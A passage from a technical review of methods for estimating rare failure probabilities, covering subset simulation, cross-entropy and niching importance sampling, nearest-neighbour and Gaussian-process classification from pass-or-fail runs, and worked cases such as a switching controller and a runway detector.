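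The formula as printed should not produce this effect. Near the origin the logistic branch is about 0.5 and the linear branch about 5, so the minimum equals the logistic branch, and subset simulation ranks the samples by u₂ and moves them to the correct point. Perhaps the published run used a different scale, since multiplying the logistic branch by 100 produces the effect without moving the failure surface. The linear branch is then smaller for nearly every input with u₁ > 0.03, and an input reaches the first threshold through the logistic branch only if u₂ is below about −3.93. A first batch of 500 samples has a 2% chance of containing such an input.

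Yang, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Robustness of Subset Simulation to Functional Forms of Limit State Functions*, studied the same sensitivity in systems with several components. Normalising the components' functions removed the effect of differences in scale but did not help when some of the functions were exponential. Their generalised version of subset simulation is robust to rewriting a component's function, as long as the rewriting preserves the function's monotonicity and failure region.

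A third case, g(u) = 15 − |u₁u₂|, has four equally near failure points, at distance 5.48. In 50 runs, subset simulation found one of these points in 1 run, two in 11, three in 29 and all four in 9. Breitung expected this to bias the estimate downwards. Kanjilal and Bect repeated the test 10,000 times with 12 in place of 15 and found no underestimate. With 500 samples per level, the mean was 1.52×10⁻⁶, against a true value of 1.33×10⁻⁶. This is because of the symmetry. The first level counts inputs in all four directions, and afterwards the share of samples that pass each threshold is the same in each direction, so samples confined to one region still give the right factors. The missed points would mislead an analyst who wants to know how the system fails, but not one who only wants P.

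In the fourth case, often called the metaball function, g is about 8 at the origin. On the straight line to the nearest failure point, near (−4.3, 0), it climbs to about 26 before dropping to zero. Samples on this rise rank last, so the thresholds remove them. The remaining samples move up or down the u₂ axis, where g falls steadily towards failure regions that are much farther away. *Asymptotic subset simulation* (Rashki, Faes and colleagues, 2025) reports a subset simulation estimate of 2.58×10⁻⁷ on a variant of this function with a true failure probability of 1.5×10⁻⁵, which is 58 times too low.

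### Whether more samples or runs help

Breitung concedes that enough samples or runs would give a good estimate in all his examples. He objects that a user cannot tell when more are needed, because nothing in the output indicates that the samples went the wrong way.

Kanjilal and Bect repeated the piecewise-linear case with ρ = 0.2, and their results show how much more is needed. In the table, "typical error" is the root-mean-square error of the logarithm, expressed as a factor.

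| Samples per level | Runs of g | Mean estimate | Standard deviation, relative to the mean | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4,527 | 3.23×10⁻⁵ | 290% | 78 times |
| 1,000 | 8,428 | 3.21×10⁻⁵ | 192% | 36 times |
| 4,000 | 29,347 | 3.26×10⁻⁵ | 92% | 5 times |

The true value is 3.19×10⁻⁵, so the mean is right in every row. With 500 samples per level, most individual estimates are far too low, and a minority are high enough to offset them in the mean.

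Averaging repeated estimates therefore works, but it leaves little or none of the method's saving over plain sampling. With 500 samples per level, reaching a standard error of 10% takes about 840 repetitions, or 3.8 million runs of g, compared with 3.1 million for plain sampling. With 4,000 samples per level, the total falls to 2.5 million, only about a fifth fewer than plain sampling needs.

As with importance sampling, the error computed from a single run does not account for regions that the run never sampled. Rashki and colleagues note that the usual formula also tends to underestimate this error. Breitung ran a well-behaved example 500 times and found that the estimates were strongly skewed. Their logarithms were close to normally distributed, so an interval computed on the logarithmic scale is more appropriate than one based on the mean and standard deviation.

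### When many samples share one value

Ranking fails on a flat region because the samples there tie. Suppose g equals 2 for 97% of inputs, 1 for almost all the others, and 0 for a few failures. Of 1,000 samples, about 970 have the value 2, so the 100th lowest value is also 2. If the program uses 2 as its threshold, every input qualifies and the true factor is 1. Recording it as 0.1 makes the estimate ten times too low, and the next level can repeat the mistake. If the program uses 1 instead, the true factor is 0.03, and recording 0.1 makes the estimate more than three times too high.

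A random forest can easily behave like this, because all its trees may agree over most of the safe region. So can a power grid like the one in the section on smoothing. *An adaptive subset simulation algorithm for system reliability analysis* (Chan, Papaioannou and Straub, 2022) addresses the problem by letting the algorithm set both the share that passes and the number of samples at each level. In the example, the algorithm would set the threshold at 1, record the observed share of about 3%, and draw roughly 3,300 samples if the next level needs 100 seeds.

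They also discuss two ways to move the chains. One works in standard normal space, as in the ordinary method. The other is an independent Metropolis–Hastings sampler, designed for inputs that are themselves discrete, such as a line that is either working or broken. The four test problems are a single variable with several states, a flow problem with many inputs, a binomial experiment and a power grid with 39 nodes. In the grid problem, the distribution function of g rises in visible jumps.

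The alternative is to replace the discrete problem with an equivalent continuous one. For networks, one way is to give each component an artificial repair time and follow the network as its components return to service. Chan (2024), in *Adaptive Monte Carlo methods for network reliability assessment*, notes that such a replacement usually has to be derived anew for each problem. Chan reports that the adaptive algorithm performs better than established network methods, including one based on artificial repair times, and applies it to a synthetic grid with 2,000 nodes. The failure samples also show which components contribute most to failure.

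No choice of threshold can help if g takes only two values, one for pass and one for fail. Without values in between to define intermediate events, subset simulation cannot split P into larger conditional probabilities, and the adaptive algorithm becomes plain sampling.

Small steps in g do little harm. *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* has a financial example where g counts how many of 30, 100 or 250 loans produce a loss. Two related methods, sequential importance sampling and improved cross-entropy, gave mean estimates within about 6% of the reference for all three portfolio sizes. But for the largest portfolio, individual estimates from sequential importance sampling varied by 145%.

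### Cross-entropy sampling

The cross-entropy method fits a sampling distribution at each level instead of running Markov chains. It chooses the parameters that maximise the average log density of the samples, weighted by how well each represents the current target. The original version uses the same thresholds on g as subset simulation, and the improved version uses the smoothed indicator Φ(−g/σ).

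The ranking problem remains, and a fitted distribution can make it harder to notice. The next table gives mean estimates for Breitung's piecewise-linear function from 100 repetitions, with the relative standard deviation in brackets. Kinnear and DiazDelaO, who developed niching importance sampling, added inputs without changing P by replacing each original input with a scaled sum of many normal variables.

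| Inputs | Sequential importance sampling | Improved cross-entropy | Niching importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2×10⁻⁵ (280%) | 2.9×10⁻⁵ (35%) | 3.1×10⁻⁵ (7%) |
| 100 | 3.0×10⁻⁵ (231%) | 2.7×10⁻⁷ (24%) | 3.1×10⁻⁵ (10%) |
| 300 | 2.8×10⁻⁵ (273%) | 3.0×10⁻⁷ (109%) | 3.1×10⁻⁵ (11%) |

With 100 inputs, the estimates from improved cross-entropy are too low by a factor of more than 100, but they agree with each other to within about 25%. An analyst who repeated the calculation a few times would take that agreement as confirmation. Estimates from sequential importance sampling are roughly correct on average but vary so much that the analyst would at least notice the disagreement.

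For discrete inputs, Chan's thesis extends the Bayesian version that keeps every component's fitted failure probability above zero. A single distribution that treats components as independent cannot represent cases where either one group of lines fails or another does, so the thesis uses a mixture of such distributions, again with prior information to keep the fit from relying too heavily on a few samples. One application is a 30-node grid in which a common cause can disable several components.

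### The switching controller

In the controller example, where a sensor error u₂ of 3 or more reduces the safety margin by 3, a FORM search ends at the wrong point wherever it starts. Subset simulation has a better chance of finding the region where u₂ ≥ 3 because its first level is plain sampling. An input falls in that region with probability 0.00135, so 1,000 first-level samples include at least one such input 74% of the time.

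Once such samples are present, the ranking favours them, because the switch lowers g:

| Level | Threshold on g | Share of inputs with u₂ ≥ 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | none | 0.14% |
| Most common 10% | 3.71 | 1.3% |
| 1% | 2.64 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1.70 | 52% |
| 0.01% | 0.53 | 96% |
| Failures | 0 | 99% |

The estimate still depends heavily on how many switched samples the first level happens to draw. If all later levels were exact, one switched sample among 1,000 would make the estimate about 26% too low, because it would represent 0.1% of inputs instead of the true 0.135%. Three switched samples would make the estimate 2.2 times the true value.

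If no first-level sample is switched, a chain may still cross into the switched region later, since nothing restricts u₂. But each second-level sample represents only a tenth as much probability as a first-level sample, so the estimate will usually remain too low. If no chain ever crosses, the result is as wrong as the FORM estimate. Reducing the chance of starting without a switched sample to 1% takes about 3,400 first-level samples. If the controller switched at a sensor error of 4 instead of 3, 1,000 samples would have only a 3% chance of including a switched one.

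The jump itself does no damage here. What matters is how often the first batch reaches the far side of it.

### Recent methods for separate failure regions

Kanjilal and Bect's own method, directional subset simulation, divides the input space into cones that start at the origin and gives each cone its own thresholds. Samples in a direction where g falls slowly at first are then no longer ranked against samples in other cones. On the piecewise-linear function with 500 samples per level, this reduces the typical error from a factor of 78 to about 3. The division has to suit the problem, however. When one cone contained the main failure region and half of the minor one, the typical error was a factor of 76, about as large as without cones. The obvious default, one cone for each combination of input signs, produces over a million cones with 20 inputs. Within each cone, the method still ranks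 samples by g.

Niching importance sampling searches for one failure point in each separate region before it fits a sampling distribution. It follows single chains towards lower g. To avoid exploring the same region twice, it compares g at two points with g at their midpoint, and assigns the points to different regions if the midpoint value is higher than both. On a vehicle suspension model with a failure probability of 1.32×10⁻⁶, sequential importance sampling found no failure in 100 repetitions of about 16,500 runs each. The niching method estimated 1.42×10⁻⁶ with about 2,200 runs. Its default settings allow about ten starting points, and it will almost certainly underestimate P if the number of important regions is larger than that. The method also depends on the values of g. With a pass-or-fail function, two safe points and a safe midpoint all have the same value, so the test assigns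 the points to one region.

Helal and Elvira (2026), in *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling*, train a neural network that reshapes several normal distributions into a flexible sampling distribution. A penalty for overlap pushes the components apart. For g(u) = 10 − |u₁u₂|, which has four failure regions, the relative error was 49% with two components and 2% with four, using about 72,000 runs per estimate. The method doesn't need the gradient of g, but it uses a sigmoid of g's values to guide the training. Part of each training batch comes from a very wide distribution, so the method might find failures without that guidance when g has few inputs. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines adaptive importance sampling with intermediate events, which are also defined by thresholds on g.

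Rashki and colleagues describe an approach that uses only the sign of g. It enlarges the failure region instead of raising the threshold. An input u counts as an intermediate failure if u/λ is an actual failure. The scale λ starts at, say, 0.5 and increases to 1 in steps, with Markov chains between the levels as before. On the metaball variant where subset simulation's estimate was 58 times too low, this approach estimated the failure probability as 1.55×10⁻⁵, close to the true 1.5×10⁻⁵, with 7,321 runs. Stopping after a few levels and extrapolating the rest gave 1.21×10⁻⁵ with 2,367 runs.

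The approach also suits the switching controller. At λ = 0.5, an input is an intermediate failure if doubling it causes a crash. In the switched region, this requires only u₁ ≥ 1 and u₂ ≥ 1.5, which has a probability of 1.1%. A first batch of 1,000 samples contains about 11 such inputs on average. The chance of finding none is about 1 in 40,000, compared with 26% for ordinary subset simulation.

For this to work, each enlarged region must contain the next one, so moving a failing input straight outwards must never make it safe. Rashki and colleagues warn that failure regions shaped like islands can violate this condition. One example is the car that brakes, then swerves, and crashes only when u₁ is between 4 and 5. At λ = 0.5, its intermediate failures lie between 2 and 2.5, where there are no real failures.

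## Estimating from pass-or-fail results alone

Rashki and colleagues' method of enlarging the failure region uses only the sign of g, but it still relies on an assumption about the region's shape. Plain random sampling, or Monte Carlo sampling, needs no such assumption. Kinks, jumps and flat regions in g cannot bias its estimate, because each run contributes only a pass or a fail.

### What a count of failures can show

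With N runs, the relative standard error of the estimate is √((1 − P)/(PN)). For rare failures this is about one over the square root of the expected number of failures, so reducing the error to 10% takes about 100 failures, or 100/P runs. For the switching controller, where P is 3.1×10⁻⁵, that means 3.2 million runs. At one second each, they would take 37 days on one machine or nine hours on a hundred. The formula does not depend on the number of inputs, so for the same P, a system with 1,000 inputs needs no more runs than a system with two.

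A test without any failures still puts an upper limit on the failure probability P. The chance of N safe runs in a row is (1 − P)ᴺ, which drops below 5% once P exceeds about 3/N, so the 95% upper limit is about 3/N. A single failure in N runs raises it to about 4.7/N. Showing that P is below 10⁻⁶ at this confidence level takes about three million runs without a failure. The limit applies only to the version tested, so the count starts again if the developers retrain the network.

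When there are few inputs, sampling from a wider distribution can reduce the number of runs without using the value of g. For the controller, tripling the standard deviation of every input and reweighting the failures cuts the runs needed for a 10% error from 3.2 million to about 28,000. But every input adds variation to the weights, even if it has no effect on the outcome. With eight irrelevant inputs added to the controller, the same method needs about 15 million runs, more than plain sampling needs.

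### Classifying inputs by their nearest neighbour

Vořechovský saves runs by assuming that an input probably has the same result as the closest input already tested. His method works in standard normal space:

1. Before any failure is known, take candidate points from a series of spheres around the origin. The first sphere leaves 10% of the probability outside it, the second 1%, the third 0.1%, and so on. With two inputs, the first four spheres (circles, in this case) carry 5, 10, 15 and 19 points.
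2. After the first failure, add candidates scattered around each known failure. Keep only those whose two nearest tested points have different results, since the boundary probably passes close to them.
3. Run the system at the candidate with the highest value of ψ = lⁿ√(f(c)f(s)). Here n is the number of inputs, s is the tested point nearest to candidate c, l is the distance between them, and f is the normal density.
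4. Classify every untested input by the result at its nearest tested point.
5. To estimate P, draw random points from a ring around the origin and classify them in the same way. The estimate is the probability of the ring times the share of points classified as failures.

ψ approximates how much probability the next run would settle. With two inputs and only the origin tested, a candidate at distance 1 has a ψ of 0.12, one at distance 2 has 0.23, and one at distance 4 has 0.05. The closest candidate would settle too small an area, and the farthest lies where inputs are too improbable to matter. Vořechovský suggests stopping when ψ falls below about a hundredth of the estimated failure probability, but warns that this does not guarantee every important region has been found.

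The ring's inner radius is the distance to the closest point classified as a failure, and the probability beyond its outer radius is negligible. Sampling in the ring requires no runs of the system, so the analyst can use many thousands of points, which makes the reported error very small. But as Vořechovský stresses, this error covers only the sampling, not mistakes in the classification, so it can be small even when the tested points have missed a failure region.

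The method avoids the error that a FORM search makes on the switching controller. The first four circles have 49 points in total, and if the points on each circle are evenly spaced, there is about a 95% chance that at least one lands in the region where the controller steers and crashes.

### Tests with two inputs

Most of Vořechovský's test problems have two inputs. The table compares the approximate number of runs his estimate needed to become accurate with the number needed by methods that use the value of g.

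| Problem | True failure probability | Runs, pass or fail only | Runs, using the value of g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven equally near failure points | 2.6×10⁻³ | 70 | Thousands (subset simulation) |
| Four failure modes | 2.2×10⁻³ | 80 | 24 to 3,943 (published methods) |
| Metaball function | 1.1×10⁻⁵ | 40 | Several thousand (subset simulation) |
| Truss that snaps through | 2.6×10⁻⁵ | 100 | Over 10,000 (subset simulation) |
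| Twenty small pockets and an outer region | 0.073 | Estimate stays near 0.034 | Not compared |

The truss is the closest of these to a controller that switches. Its two bars form a shallow arch, with a random load at the top and a random bend in one bar. Under a heavy load the arch snaps downwards, so its top ends up about 1 metre either above or below the supports. The first failure came after 30 runs. A FORM search used 122 runs and gave a failure probability of 5.9×10⁻⁶, less than a quarter of the correct value.

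Vořechovský also fitted a smooth surrogate to the values of g at the points his method had tested. The surrogate oscillated around the jump and gave a failure probability of about 0.8, which is about 30,000 times too high. The nearest-neighbour rule gave an accurate estimate from the same points. On the problem with four failure modes, where g has no jumps, the smooth surrogate did better than the nearest-neighbour rule and needed as few as 20 runs.

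When a solver crashes for some inputs, the method refines the boundary of the crash region and separately estimates the probability that an input falls inside it. An analyst needs that probability to bound the effect of the crashes.

The 2023 successor, described in *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition*, connects the tested points into a mesh of triangles, or their equivalents in higher dimensions. A triangle counts as safe if all its corners are safe, as a failure if they all fail, and as mixed otherwise. Everything outside the mesh is unexplored, so the method gives four probabilities instead of one. Suppose a system with a single input is safe at −3, 0 and 3 and fails at 4.5. The stretch from −3 to 3 counts as safe and holds 99.73% of the probability. The mixed stretch holds about 0.135%, and the two unexplored ends together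 hold about the same, so further runs could still reclassify about 0.27%. The mesh gets harder to build as inputs are added, and the method works best with no more than eight.

### Small pockets and thin strips

Both methods can go wrong when safe points surround a small failure region. In the test with twenty pockets, Vořechovský's method had found only eight after about 130 runs, and its estimate was less than half the true value. Repeating the procedure did not fully solve the problem, because the spheres had too few points on them to hit all the pockets near the origin. Plain sampling would need about 1,300 runs to reach a standard error of 10% on this test.

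A wider strip causes no difficulty. In another of his tests, safe and failing strips alternate, and the first failing strip lies between 3.27 and 4.13 units from the origin. The estimate was accurate after about 60 runs, before the method had found the safe strip beyond the failing one.

The strip between 2 and 2.001, from the section on jumps, is a much harder case. If the analyst tests all 102 points on the first six circles, the chance that any of them lands in the strip is about 1%. If none does, the method counts everything inside the sixth circle as safe and leaves only one part in a million unexplored, although the true failure probability is 5.4×10⁻⁵. Plain sampling would probably miss the strip in 102 runs too, but its upper limit would be 2.9%, which is above the true value. Plain sampling needs about 55,000 runs for a 95% chance of hitting the strip.

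Learned systems differ in whether they have such regions. For image classifiers under random noise, the evidence described earlier suggests that isolated pockets are not the usual case, but an image has far too many inputs for these methods. A controller tested on a handful of scenario parameters has few enough inputs, but a switch between actions can confine its failures to a thin strip, and a decision tree can fail in a single small box. The assumption is so least certain for the learned systems where these methods are most practical.

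### Learning the boundary

The nearest-neighbour rule produces a jagged boundary, but other classifiers can produce a smoother one from the same results. A support vector machine, for example, separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them, and that boundary can be curved.

Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026), in *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, explain why classification suits a function with jumps. The usual approach is to fit a surrogate to the values of g and find the points where it equals the threshold. If g jumps from 1 to −10, there may be no such points, even though the boundary between safe and failing inputs is clear. A surrogate that blurs the jump can also put the boundary in the wrong place. A classifier can be trained using only which side of the threshold each run fell on.

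The choice of the next run matters as much as the type of classifier. Basudhar and Missoum's 2008 rule, described in *Surrogate-assisted reliability-based design optimization* (2019), picks the point on the estimated boundary farthest from all earlier runs. Betti and colleagues instead send random walkers along the estimated boundary and choose a well-spread subset of the places the walkers visit. In their tests, this often reached a given accuracy with fewer runs than existing methods, and the advantage grew with the curvature of the boundary and the number of inputs. But they aim to map the whole boundary, whereas a failure probability depends mostly on the parts where inputs are likely.

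In *An efficient, accurate, and interpretable machine learning method*, Zhu and Estep (2026) build the boundary from many small linear pieces, each fitted to neighbouring points with opposite results. The method also uses gradients to align the pieces with the boundary, so it does not rely on pass-or-fail results alone. With 40 to 200 training points and two to four inputs, their classifier was among the best two or three on three of the four test problems. The tests give little evidence of how it performs on rare failures, because the failure probabilities ranged from 0.12 to 0.54, which plain sampling can estimate to within 10% in fewer than 800 runs.

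Accuracy is also a poor measure of a classifier when failures are rare. A classifier that labeled every input to the switching controller safe would be 99.997% accurate but would estimate the failure probability as zero.

### Bayesian safety validation of a runway detector

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value at every untested input and also gives the uncertainty of each prediction. They fit it to pass-or-fail results, converted so that its predictions are probabilities of failure. In each round, the method chooses three inputs to test:

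- a likely input where the model is most uncertain, to look for new failure regions
- an input near the estimated boundary, where the predicted probability is close to one half
- a random input from the predicted failure region, to refine the part that matters most for the estimate.

The second choice can fail badly on its own. On a problem with two separate square failure regions, placing all 90 runs on the boundary gave an error of 94%, because the method can find one region and miss the other. Choosing runs only for uncertainty gave an error of 4.4%, and combining all three rules gave 3.6%.

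Moss and colleagues also compared their rules with four simpler ways of spreading 999 runs over the input space, using the same Gaussian process for all of them. On a problem designed to resemble the runway detector, the error in the estimated failure probability was 0.7% with their rules and between 26% and 58% with the others. Of the four simpler designs, an evenly spaced grid had the highest classification accuracy, 99.3%, but also the largest error in the failure probability.

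The runway detector is a neural network that finds the corners of a runway in camera images from a landing aircraft. A flight simulator produced the images from two inputs, the glide slope angle and the distance to the runway. The angle followed a normal distribution with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5, and shorter distances were more likely than longer ones. A run counted as a failure if the network did not detect the runway. Of 999 runs, 571 were failures, which lay in several separate regions of the input space. The estimated failure probability was 5.8×10⁻³, and the estimate settled after just over 400 runs.

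This is useful for finding failures, since plain sampling would have produced only about six in the same number of runs. The probability estimate is harder to judge because the true value is unknown. A settled estimate shows that new runs no longer change the model, which would also happen if the model had missed a region. The final figure comes from the model's predictions on a 500-by-500 grid of inputs, so the usual guarantee that importance sampling is unbiased applies to the model, not the detector. About 17,000 plain sampling runs would have checked the result to within 10%.

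The errors can go in either direction, unlike those of Deep-PrAE, whose learned failure region contains every real failure if its monotonicity assumption holds. Running the real detector on a final set of weighted samples would remove the dependence on the model's classifications, if the samples could reach every failure region. Moss and colleagues do something similar for systems with random outcomes, where the same input can pass one time and fail the next. In a simulated navigation task with a failure rate of 4.1×10⁻⁴, about 9% of the runs their method chose failed.

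### What is lost without the value of g

The value of g can show the direction of failure. For a system with ten inputs, a flat failure surface and a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, a FORM search needs 11 runs to compute the gradient, and its first step then reaches the nearest failure point. Vořechovský's method needed about 500 runs on this problem before it found any failure. His estimate was still uneven after that, because the nearest-neighbour boundary is rough and covers a large surface.

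Extra inputs lengthen the search even when they have no effect on the outcome. For the switching controller, the method would typically find its first crash after about 40 runs. Adding eight irrelevant inputs raises this to roughly 260, although the failure probability stays the same. Drawing the boundary then takes many more runs because the tested points lie far apart. Vořechovský considers problems with several tens of inputs or more an open challenge. Moss and colleagues' grid would grow even faster, requiring 31 trillion points to keep the same resolution with five inputs instead of two.

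A pass-or-fail record also doesn't show how close each run came to failing. Suppose 1,000 simulated drives end without a collision. A smallest gap of 3 metres across all the drives is more reassuring than one of 1 centimetre, but the count gives the same upper limit on the collision probability, 0.3%, in both cases. The gap is informative only if it shrinks gradually as the inputs approach those that cause a collision. With a controller that switches abruptly, every recorded gap can be large even though a small change in the inputs would cause a collision.

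Much of the recent work on surrogates still relies on the value of g. Moran and Morato (2026), in *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning*, fit a Gaussian process to g (a method also called Kriging) and choose each run by weighing the prediction's uncertainty against its closeness to zero. Their adaptive rules met every error target in their tests, while the performance of widely used rules varied by problem. Even with the values of g, a surrogate can miss a failure mode and underestimate the failure probability, a problem that the subtitle of *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis* (2026) describes as "the unconservative estimates left by unlearned failure modes".

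Searches along lines need only the sign of g. Given a safe point and a failing one, ten runs locate a boundary between them to within a thousandth of their original distance, because each run halves the interval left to search. But these searches find only one crossing on each line and can miss a second failure region or a safe gap.
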